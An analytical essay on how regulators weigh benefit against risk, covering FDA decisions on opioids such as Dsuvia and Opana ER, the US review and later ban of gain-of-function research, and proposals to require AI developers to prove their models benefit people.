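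The FDA approved Dsuvia on 2 November 2018 with restrictions designed to keep it out of people's homes. Only certified settings with medical supervision, such as hospitals, surgical centres and emergency departments, could use it, and a health professional had to give it to the patient. *FDA Approves Sublingual Opioid Despite Controversy* (Potts) quotes a further condition, that doctors reserve it for patients whose other options had failed or seemed likely to fail. These rules protect patients' households well, because patients never take a tablet home. Theft by hospital staff is harder to prevent, and the FDA noted in its draft framework of June 2019 that hospital-only opioids might need extra measures to keep them in the building.

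The two sides were partly answering different questions. The committee voted on whether Dsuvia's benefits outweighed its risks, while the critics asked whether anyone needed it. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, acknowledged this in an unusual statement on the day of the approval, writing that the criticism raised a question about how far the agency should judge each opioid solely on its own merits. He defended the approval, pointing to the "very tight restrictions" on Dsuvia, and said he would seek authority to consider whether the market already had too many similar drugs. That authority might let the FDA refuse an opioid that filled no unmet need. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA announces review of opioid approval process* lists other new powers that Congress had given the agency in October 2018, including the power to order studies of opioids' efficacy. But the draft framework that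 the FDA published the following June still did not require superiority.

Dsuvia's approval seems defensible under the law as it stood. The military argument was plausible, the restrictions addressed the most likely route to harm, and the committee had voted clearly in favour. The case for approval was weaker for ordinary hospital patients with a working drip, because the tablet offered them much less. Approval for trauma and battlefield use alone would have matched the stated need more closely, though the condition that other options must have failed partly serves the same purpose.

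### Whether patients should lose a drug because others misuse it

Healio's *FDA panel rules Opana ER's risks outweigh benefits* (2017) reported that, after the Opana vote, Endo said the drug had a favourable balance of benefit and risk "when used as intended in appropriate patients". That may well have been true. Patients who take their tablets as directed suffer for other people's choices if the FDA removes the drug because others inject it. Police, doctors and addiction clinics can deal with misuse directly. The D.C. Circuit's methadone ruling also gives these patients some legal support.

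But many of the people harmed, such as a toddler who finds a tablet or someone who caught HIV from a partner who had injected drugs, did not choose to misuse opioids. The line between patients and misusers is also blurred because, as the FDA points out in its draft, a patient can become addicted while following the label exactly.

The disagreement depends most on what the patient would lose. Someone taking Opana ER could usually switch to another long-acting opioid, although switching is a burden and some patients tolerate one opioid better than another. A wounded soldier with no drip may have no alternative. When a drug has no good substitute, a regulator has strong reason, before refusing it, to look for restrictions that keep it from misusers but not from patients. When there are several substitutes, patients lose much less if the regulator acts to protect other people. The patient's argument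 is therefore a good reason to count her loss in full, but not to ignore harm to everyone else.

### Opioid decisions in 2025 and 2026

Endo's argument also depends on a well-established benefit to patients, which has not been shown for long-term opioid use. On 31 July 2025 the FDA ordered changes to the labels of all opioid painkillers. HHS's *FDA updates opioid risk labels* acknowledged that there were no adequate, well-controlled studies of long-term effectiveness. The agency had approved OxyContin, the best-known brand of oxycodone, without data supporting its long-term use for many of the patients who later received it. The new labels summarise the risks of long-term use measured in two large observational studies, warn that these risks rise with the dose, and drop wording that doctors might have read as support for indefinite treatment. The FDA also required a randomised trial of the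 benefits and risks of long-term use. Until that trial reports, reviewers have to weigh the risks without good evidence of the benefit.

The FDA's framework is still a draft seven years after the first version. The version now on the agency's website, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), is dated May 2026 and marked "Not for implementation". To deal with leftover tablets in people's homes, the FDA already requires opioid companies to make prepaid envelopes available so that patients can post them back. In 2026 it asked for comments on requiring home disposal products as well, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, gave the risk to family members as one reason.

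Better alternatives to opioids change what a new opioid is compared with. In January 2025 the FDA approved Journavx, the first of a new class of non-opioid drugs for moderate to severe acute pain. To encourage more non-opioid painkillers, the agency revised its advice to companies in *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Acute Pain* (2026). A company may be able to state on the label that its drug lets patients avoid opioids altogether or leave hospital without them. If patients only take fewer opioid doses, the company has to show that the reduction benefits them directly, for instance through fewer side effects.

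Adneuris Therapeutics (2026) has an application before the FDA to sell cebranopadol, a painkiller that acts partly on the same receptor as ordinary opioids. The application will give reviewers some evidence on misuse, because the company compared the drug's potential for abuse directly with that of existing pain drugs. The company reports that this potential may be significantly lower for cebranopadol, though these are its own findings. Even a careful laboratory comparison would leave open how people might tamper with the drug after it went on sale.

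The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controls the total supply of opioids by setting yearly production quotas. Anson, in *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027*, reports that the DEA has cut the supply of most opioids by about 70 per cent since 2015. To help set the next quotas, the FDA forecast that medical use of the most tightly controlled prescription opioids would fall by 9.68 per cent in 2027. Anson objects that use is falling because doctors prescribe less, and that patients' need for pain relief has not fallen. Quotas can limit the total amount of opioids in circulation, which approval decisions on single drugs cannot do, but they also limit supply for patients. The DEA is raising the quota for hydromorphone by about a fifth because of shortages of the injectable form, which hospitals use for surgery and severe trauma.

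### Estimating harm for other products open to misuse

Opana ER's history is relevant to makers of anything people can misuse, from painkillers to AI models, because a safeguard can stop most misuse and still increase the total harm. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people snort a drug and one in 100 of them suffers serious harm each year, which makes ten cases. A new tablet leads 700 of them to stop misusing the drug, and the other 300 start injecting it, with a risk of one in 20. That makes 15 cases, though a company that counted only snorting would record a success. If the new route is k times as dangerous as the old one, the safeguard reduces harm only when fewer than one in k users switch to the new route. Here k is five, so the safeguard increases harm once more than 20 per cent switch. The FDA's announcement about Opana ER did not estimate how many people had stopped misusing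 it altogether.

Comparing a new opioid with existing ones can also mislead regulators by hiding the deaths caused by additional prescriptions. If existing opioids caused 60 deaths among non-patients per million prescriptions and a new one were equally dangerous, it would add no deaths as long as each of its prescriptions replaced one for an older drug. But it would add 20 deaths per million prescriptions if a third of them went to patients who would otherwise have received no opioid. A regulator who compared the drugs prescription by prescription would miss those 20 deaths, and would make the same mistake with the next drug, which it would compare with a market that already included this one. Gottlieb's proposal to consider the number of similar drugs would have addressed this problem.

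Taking Opana ER off the market prevented infections only among people who stopped injecting or moved to something safer. Those who switched to injecting heroin or another opioid faced much the same risk of HIV as before.

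## The US review of research that could start a pandemic

Between 2014 and 2017 the US government deliberated over whether to fund gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which natural strains threaten people and to help prepare vaccines. That knowledge saves lives only if other people act on it, perhaps years later. The risk is that a virus could escape from a laboratory and spread around the world, and almost none of its victims would have had anything to do with the research. Misuse of an opioid painkiller, by comparison, usually harms only a few people besides the user. The deliberation was the government's most explicit attempt to weigh such a diffuse benefit against a small chance of catastrophe.

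### The pause and the two commissions

The argument began in 2011, after two research teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, reviewed their papers before publication. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They later extended the pause, and a year after announcing it, they decided themselves that the work could resume.

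The government took over that judgement in October 2014, after federal laboratories had admitted to mishandling anthrax and bird flu. The White House science office paused funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) explains that the office wanted a deliberation that would end in a new funding policy to replace the pause.

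The advisory board, NSABB, had to advise on the design of a risk and benefit assessment, then recommend how the government should evaluate proposed experiments. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016) records that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. Gryphon's contract was worth $1.1 million, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. By May 2016 the process had also included six public meetings of the board and two workshops at the National Academies, according to the NSABB report.

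The public had little time to check the numbers in Gryphon's draft, which came out in December 2015 and ran to about a thousand pages. Klotz (2015) had less than a month before the deadline for comments, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on laboratory accidents.

### How Gryphon modelled the risk

Gryphon split its work into four parts. Three covered the risks of laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, and misuse of published information, and the fourth covered benefits. Only the accident part was fully numerical. The study's leader, Casagrande (2016), calls the security assessment "semi-quantitative" in the presentation *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. That is understandable, because past data cannot show how often a thief will try to steal a virus.

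The analysts modeled accidents in stages. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that would have to coincide, such as a spill and a leaking respirator. They also estimated the risk from earthquakes. A branching-process model then estimated whether an infection would die out or start a growing outbreak, and another model simulated the outbreak's spread through the world's population to estimate illnesses and deaths.

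The branching-process step shows why transmissibility matters so much. If each infected person infects R others on average, then under simple assumptions the chance that a single case starts a lasting outbreak is 1 − 1/R when R is above 1, and zero otherwise. Raising R from 1.25 to 2 raises that chance from 20 to 50 per cent, which makes a pandemic two and a half times as likely to follow from the same accident. This comparison does not count the additional people the faster outbreak would reach.

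Gryphon could not turn this into a reliable absolute figure, because nobody had collected good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, how often equipment fails and how often people become infected as a result. Instead, it reported the risk of modified viruses relative to the natural strains they came from. Expected deaths per year of research are a × p × D, where a is the rate of laboratory infections, p is the chance that an infection spreads widely, and D is the death toll if it does. If workers handle both viruses in the same way, a is the same for each and cancels when one total is divided by the other. The analysts could therefore say that a modified strain was, for instance, five times as dangerous as its natural parent without knowing the absolute risk of either.

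This is a measure of marginal risk, like the FDA's comparison of a new opioid with those already on sale, and it has a similar weakness. A fivefold increase is trivial if the expected toll starts at one death in a thousand years, but not if it starts at 1,000 deaths a year. The answer also depends on the strain chosen for comparison. In a February 2016 presentation to the National Academies, Casagrande's team discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu virus as a comparator. Almost any modified strain would look tolerable next to a virus that killed tens of millions of people, though that may only mean that research on the 1918 virus also deserves scrutiny.

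Gryphon found that some modifications, particularly those that made a strain spread more easily or evade existing immunity, could raise the risk well above that of the natural virus, while others hardly changed it.

### Benefits described in words

Gryphon Scientific assessed benefits by reading the scientific literature and interviewing people who might use the results. Its *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) includes questions for researchers in wildlife and farm animal health and for people involved in flu surveillance. The analysts asked what each type of experiment had contributed to vaccines, drugs and surveillance, and whether safer research could contribute the same.

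The most direct benefits came from fairly routine work. Makers of seasonal vaccines need flu strains that grow well, and researchers need coronaviruses adapted to laboratory animals so they can test treatments. The benefits were less certain for experiments that make a dangerous virus more transmissible. Their results might help officials recognise a threatening strain in wild birds, but a mutation that increases transmission in one strain may not do so in another, and the warning would help only if officials acted on it.

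The board received numbers for the risk of accidents but only descriptions of the benefits, so it could not subtract one from the other. FDA reviewers at least know from a trial how many relapses a drug prevents. In the board's case, "useful for surveillance" could have meant ten lives saved in a century or a hundred thousand.

Benefits could also have been estimated with a chain of probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that natural flu pandemics occur three times a century and kill a million people each, an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a research programme raises the chance of having an early vaccine by one percentage point, and that such a vaccine would prevent a fifth of the deaths. The programme would then save an average of 60 lives a year. If an escaped strain would kill ten million people, the programme would do more good than harm only if the chance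 of its laboratories causing a pandemic were below about one in 170,000 a year.

Every number in that example is disputable, but so were many in the accident model. Writing them down would have shown the board what its members had to believe about the benefits to accept a given risk. Verbal descriptions don't show this, and they make it easy to count a benefit at its full value when it depends on four or five other things going right.

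### The dispute over the chance of an escape

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, was the best-known critic of the research. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) based their argument on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments drawn up after the Second World War. They interpreted the code as allowing experiments that endanger life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risks and safer means could not achieve those benefits.

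Later in 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published an absolute estimate of the risk in the journal *mBio*. They used federal records of high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections among workers in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or about one for every 500 years that a laboratory operates. Drawing on published models, they put the chance that one infected worker would start an extensive outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 for each laboratory-year.

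Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths for a pandemic. The upper figure corresponds to a virus that infects a third of the world's population and kills 60 per cent of those infected, about the recorded death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1. They concluded that each laboratory-year of this research carried an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. Both figures assume a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. With a chance of one in 10,000, the lower figure would be 200.

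Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who had led one of the two bird flu studies, replied in the same journal in 2015. He objected to applying an average for all high-containment laboratories to his own, which had unusually strict precautions. His staff worked with the virus in sealed cabinets, wore respirators and had been vaccinated against H5N1, and antiviral drugs and quarantine were available if something went wrong. After allowing for these measures, he calculated that a worker would catch the virus and pass it to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

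His probability is about three in 100 billion a year, at least three million times lower than that of Lipsitch and Inglesby. Chance alone cannot account for the difference. Four infections is a small number, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs only from about one to ten, so the true average could be between one infection in 2,000 laboratory-years and one in 200, a tenfold range. The remaining difference comes from deciding which laboratories to use as the reference group and how much credit to give each precaution. If each precaution cuts the risk tenfold, six or seven of them are enough to explain the whole gap.

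Multiplying them in this way is valid only if the precautions fail independently, but several often fail together in laboratory accidents. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled live anthrax without proper protection because they believed colleagues had killed it. Workers who think a sample is harmless see no need for either a respirator or a sealed cabinet. Vaccination would still protect them, so Fouchier was right to count it separately.

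There is also no way to confirm a figure as low as his. By the rule of three, 2,000 laboratory-years without an infection would show only that the rate was probably below one in 670 a year. His estimate therefore depends on his model being right. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the model overlooks a route of escape, and that this route has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year. That alone would add a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his total.

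Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is a more believable starting point because it uses recorded infections. But it may well be too high for the best laboratories, and the recorded infections involved other organisms, which do not spread as flu does. The invented programme described earlier had to stay below one in 170,000 a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate would rule the research out, while Fouchier's would easily allow it. The government's decision depended on this number more than on anything else, but Gryphon's relative method did not require choosing one.

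### What the ethicist and the board advised

The philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote NIH's ethical analysis, published in 2016 as *Gain-of-Function Research*. He set out Lipsitch's position carefully and noted an obvious difficulty with it, that the Nuremberg Code protects participants in experiments, and the people at risk from an escaped virus are not participants. Lipsitch and his co-authors answered that the ethical reasons behind such codes apply to any risky research. If anything, those reasons are stronger here, since people exposed to an escaped virus, unlike volunteers, cannot refuse the risk.

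Selgelid also stressed Lipsitch's requirement that the research be judged by its marginal benefits over safer approaches. If a safer study could provide 80 per cent of the same knowledge, only the remaining 20 per cent counts in favour of the dangerous one. New drugs do not have to pass a test this hard, which seems justified because a patient who takes an inferior drug usually bears the risk herself.

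He placed studies on a spectrum from acceptable to unacceptable but did not suggest a threshold between the two. He advised that any study the government funded should be as close as possible to the acceptable end. This is sensible advice, but an official deciding on a particular grant still has to judge how close the study must be to that end.

In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and recommended reviewing those before funding them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework and lifted the pause in December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives the framework's main definitions. It covered pathogens that were likely to be highly transmissible, capable of uncontrollable spread in humans and highly virulent,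 but only if researchers had enhanced them, so it excluded strains found in nature, however dangerous.

A panel of officials from several fields had to find that the potential risks were justified compared with the potential benefits to society, and that no equally effective and safer method could answer the same question. The second requirement is close to the test Lipsitch had argued for. The deliberation established which experiments needed special review and that researchers had to show why safer work would not be enough, but it left panel members to decide case by case what chance of a pandemic was too high and how much a piece of knowledge was worth.

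Outsiders couldn't see how the reviewers weighed benefit against risk. The Department of Health and Human Services approved two influenza projects in 2018, and the public learned of it only when the magazine *Science* reported it the following year. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and to require approval from senior officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and what safeguards they had, but did not report this more widely. The panel's judgement is hard to trust when its reasons are secret. The FDA relies on judgement just as much, but it publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

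### From case-by-case review to a ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework. Researchers would have had to write a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks, and get both approved by a committee at their own institution before applying for a grant. *New USG DURC policy*, an essay from the campaign group Biosafety Now, objected that the department funding the research would still judge its national security risks. This is a conflict of interest that drug regulation largely avoids, because the FDA does not develop the drugs it reviews.

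The policy never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order also directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. Funders had to suspend similar work in the United States, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices it issued in May and June 2025 to carry this out.

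The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers a project only if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy applies to all biological agents, whereas earlier rules concentrated on listed agents or on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

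This resembles a risk ceiling, which ignores benefits, except that a footnote to the definition says some research will help to develop medical countermeasures and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. The policy does not specify how much benefit would take a project out of the banned category, or whether any amount could. Gryphon's 2016 assessment had a separate part on benefits, whereas the policy covers them in a footnote and leaves the details to reviewers.

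If a project might qualify as dangerous, a new independent board has to review it before an agency can fund it. The researcher and a committee at the institution first prepare a full risk-benefit assessment, and the board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The board's official task is to make sure the project does not meet the definition of banned research, but it is supposed to base its recommendation on the risk-benefit assessment. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which partly addresses the complaints about secrecy.

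The policy describes probabilities in words, not numbers. Work counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", and the policy bans it if the risk is "substantial". One scientist might take "non-trivial" to mean one per cent and another ten. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, while reporting harmless work delays it by only a few months. Careful scientists will therefore report too much or avoid the subject. Some over-reporting is reasonable to avoid a pandemic, but nobody has estimated how much useful research would be lost.

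Researchers have criticized the policy for different reasons. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, thinks the new ones could turn out too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects the policy to discourage all research into infectious disease.

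The ban also covers only federally funded research. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop such research everywhere. Purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is generally exempt, though the White House will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap. The policy does not set up a national record of laboratory accidents, so a future assessment like Gryphon's would face the same shortage of data.

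As of early October 2026, the rules are not fully in force. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the review board. The policy gives two conflicting deadlines for issuing guidance, 120 days and 180 days, which fall in mid-November and mid-January. Until the board and the guidance are in place, the 2025 suspension continues. It covers 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

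## Proposals to make AI developers prove benefit

The officials who reviewed gain-of-function research had estimates of its risks but only descriptions of its benefits. In 2023 and 2024 several people proposed regulating advanced AI the way the FDA regulates medicines, but most of their proposals would have left an AI regulator in much the same position. The proposals borrowed the rule that companies must test products before selling them and the regulator's power to refuse approval, but made much less use of the requirement, part of US drug law since 1962, that a company prove its product works.

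### Five versions of an FDA for AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, gave the idea wide publicity at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), his first priority was "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes another of his suggestions, an FDA-like regime for large-scale deployment "balancing risks and benefit". The two tests differ, because a model with a small risk and no use might pass a safety review but would fail a test that weighed its risk against its benefit. The second suggestion would require a regulator to weigh benefits, but Marcus's phrase doesn't specify whose benefits count or who should measure them.

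The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It defines efficacy as the probability of benefit to people in a defined population from a technology applied to a given medical problem. It is unclear how to apply that definition to a model with no defined population or problem. The institute writes that regulation should strike "a risk-benefit balance", but under the approval process it describes, developers would have to prove "safety and reliability". It also suggests that regulators develop tests of what models can do, and possibly minimum scores that models must reach before sale. Reliability is closer to efficacy than safety is, but a model can perform a task reliably without benefiting anyone.

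The institute is more specific about companies that use general-purpose models. A regulator for medicine or energy would decide whether they could use a model in its sector, and earlier approval of the model would make that decision easier. The FDA already does something similar when a medical device contains off-the-shelf software.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers prove safety but not benefit. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and afterwards the developer would run an experiment to show that the model met each one. Salvador notes that the FDA also demands efficacy, but models the scheme mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. That choice makes sense if AI buyers resemble airlines. An airline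 can judge a new plane's passenger capacity and fuel use for itself, so it needs a regulator's help mainly with safety questions, such as whether the wings are strong enough.

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell ask whether the conditions for such a regime exist. A regulator must be able to identify the product and the company, measure the risks through tests, observe the testing, and catch developers who evade the rules. Carpenter and Ezell discuss these conditions almost entirely in terms of risk, but some of the same problems would affect evidence of benefit. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Developers and their customers alter AI models by training them further or building other software around them, so a buyer may learn little about one version from a study showing that another is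 useful.

### AI Now's argument

Of the five, only the AI Now Institute makes proof of benefit central. It set out its position in a memo, written after a discussion among experts on the FDA and AI, and then in a longer report. It argues that because AI will always carry some potential for harm, regulators should ask whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms, which requires evidence about both. Policymakers have concentrated on risk, however, and the institute maintains that clear evidence of specific benefits is missing. It would therefore require developers to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses, what good it does and where it fails.

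The AI Now Institute says regulators should not measure benefit mainly by profit or growth, since a product can make money for its owner while doing little for society. In its memo, the institute also predicts that judging efficacy could be an "existential challenge" for some kinds of AI, because researchers often fail to reproduce published results in machine learning.

The premises are hard to dispute, and they closely match the Supreme Court's reasoning about drugs in the Laetrile case. The weak step is from "the regulator needs evidence of benefit" to "the developer must supply it", since a regulator could also learn about benefits from sales, surveys or studies it paid for itself. How good the evidence has to be depends on the harm. If the regulator is confident that a product's total harm is at most *h* and its total benefit at least *b*, it can approve the product whenever *b* is larger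 than *h*, even if it has only a rough idea of either. For a spelling checker, *h* is so small that almost any benefit is enough, and a trial would waste money. For software that decides which patients get a kidney, a rough guess at *b* isn't good enough. So the argument justifies demanding proof in proportion to the possible harm, but not demanding it from every developer.

The institute also concedes that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test, and it concludes in its memo that FDA-style review fits finished applications better than the models they are built on.

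### Which AI uses are like drugs

The most common objection to an efficacy test for general-purpose models is that they have no single use to test, and it is a serious one. Suppose a regulator tested a model on 100 common tasks and found that it did well on 80 and badly on 20. Refusing approval would deprive people of the 80 good uses, while granting it would leave the 20 bad ones available to anyone. The FDA avoids this choice by approving drugs one use at a time and letting doctors decide on other uses, but people use chatbots without a professional in that role.

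A different objection is that buyers can judge usefulness for themselves, so a regulator need only check safety. Most products are treated this way. The maker of a new saucepan, for example, doesn't have to prove to a government that it is worth buying. Drugs are an exception because patients, like Banbar's grateful customers, often can't tell what a medicine did for them. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

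Only some uses of AI are credence goods, depending on whether the user can easily check the result and whether the person checking is also the one who suffers if it is wrong.

| Use | What the user can find out | Like a drug? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code that has to pass tests | Whether the program runs, usually within minutes | Mostly not, though hidden faults can appear later |
| Translating into a language the user can't read | Nothing, unless a reader complains | Yes, until somebody who knows the language checks it |
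| Advising on symptoms | Whether the patient recovered, but not whether the advice helped | Yes |
| Tutoring | Whether the lessons felt useful | Partly, since a later exam can show what the pupil learned |
| Screening job applicants | How the people hired perform, but not how those rejected would have done | Yes, and the applicants bear the cost |

Job screening shows how a useless product can keep its customers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 600 of them would do the work well. A screening tool that picks at random will choose about 60 good employees. An employer who expected only half of its recruits to succeed will be pleased and renew the contract. It could discover that the tool does no better than chance only by hiring some of the people the tool rejected, which few employers would do. The rejected applicants have the strongest reason to complain, but they have no way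 of knowing that the tool picked at random.

Buyers can mostly judge the benefit for themselves in a large share of the uses of general-purpose models, such as drafting, summarising documents they already know, and programming, but they cannot do so in some of the uses that matter most. Medical use is one of these, and testing chatbots for clinical competence, as the FDA proposed in 2026, is a reasonable response.

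### What researchers have measured

Even programmers, who can see whether their code runs, may misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 real tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

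The trial was small and the tools of early 2025 are out of date, so it does not show how fast programmers work with AI now. METR's later attempt to repeat it suggested that AI made developers faster, but many of them withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Still, what the developers in the first trial believed about their speed differed from their measured times, so users can be wrong about whether a tool saved time even when they are right that the code works.

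The clearest evidence of benefit comes from narrow uses with a comparison group. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Much like the drug trials the FDA reviews, the study had a defined group of people, a defined task, an outcome the employer cared about, and a comparison group. Its results also suggest that the tool would do little for an employer with mostly veteran staff.

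Studies of programming in 2026 show that the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on the outcome a researcher chooses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding activity is a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, and it can improve a lot while the outcome people want improves only slightly.

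Part of the reason may be that people have to check the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company under a "2x" mandate to get more out of AI. Developers there submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share examined by an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

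The researchers also compared AI-written requests with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for the size of the change. After the mandate, the AI-written ones took 22 per cent longer from start to finish and drew about 9 per cent more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of review, and the company accepted them at about the same rate, so poor quality does not seem to explain the delay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* attributes the delay to AI speeding up the writing while the number of people available to review stayed the same. The company kept pace by sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval.

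A developer could not have measured any of this in a laboratory before release, because the benefit depended on how many reviewers a customer employed and how much unreviewed code it would accept. Drugs also often do less in ordinary use than in trials, but a drug's potency does not depend on how well the hospital is staffed.

These results also make AI Now's complaint that evidence of benefit is lacking out of date. There is now good evidence on support work and a good deal of evidence on programming, though some of the programming results are disappointing. Almost all of this evidence comes from outside researchers who studied a product after its release, and it rarely shows whether a particular new model is worth having.

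### What delay would cost

Peltzman's estimate of the cost of the 1962 drug law was open to doubt, but delay does cause losses, and for AI they could be large. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a late-stage drug trial can run for one to four years and that a multi-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers replace their models within months, so a trial that long would produce results for a product no longer on sale. The institute also warns that high compliance costs could leave the market to a few large companies.

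Suppose a model would bring its users benefits worth *v* a month, testing it would take *t* months, and there is a probability *q* that the test would show that releasing the model would cause a net loss of *H*. The test is worth the wait when *q* × *H* is greater than *v* × *t*. If the benefits are $1 billion a month, the test lasts three months and the chance of a bad result is one in 50, the loss avoided has to be more than $150 billion. That may overstate the cost of waiting, because people can keep using the previous model. If the previous model provides 90 per cent of the value, the delay costs $300 million and the loss avoided need only exceed $15 billion.

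If a model simply doesn't help people much, customers lose some subscription fees before they cancel, which for most products comes nowhere near $15 billion. A loss that large would have to come from something like a serious cyberattack, and an efficacy trial would not reveal that danger. Delay is therefore a strong argument against requiring every new model to pass a general test of usefulness. It is a much weaker argument against safety testing, or against trials of credence goods such as medical advice, where a useless product can stay on sale for years.

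### Limits from free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment also restricts what a regulator can demand. The FDA controls drugs largely by controlling how companies market them, and the AI Now Institute suggests that a rule about sale might be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one about marketing. In 2012, for example, a federal appeals court overturned drug salesman Alfred Caronia's conviction for promoting an approved drug for off-label uses, because the government had prosecuted him for his speech.

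Requiring developers to prove benefit before sale raises a free speech problem when a product's output is mostly text. An official who could keep a chatbot off the market because its answers were not useful enough would be judging the value of what people read. Publishers do not have to show that a book will benefit its readers. US courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the output of AI models, so a general requirement to prove benefit would invite a long lawsuit. The government could more easily defend a rule for a specific service, such as diagnosing illness or choosing between job applicants, because it already regulates those activities when people do them.

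### Substitutes for an efficacy trial

Approving AI separately for each use is the closest counterpart to drug law. A company that wanted to sell a model as a diagnostic tool would have to prove that it diagnosed well, and the regulator would weigh that benefit against the harms in the same group of patients. This would require few new rules or institutions in sectors that already have a regulator, such as medicine. The approach fails when people use a general chatbot for diagnosis and no company has offered it for that purpose. Off-label use would then be the norm. A regulator could decide that a developer has in effect offered a use once the developer knows that millions of people rely on it, but the regulator would need usage data that developers hold.

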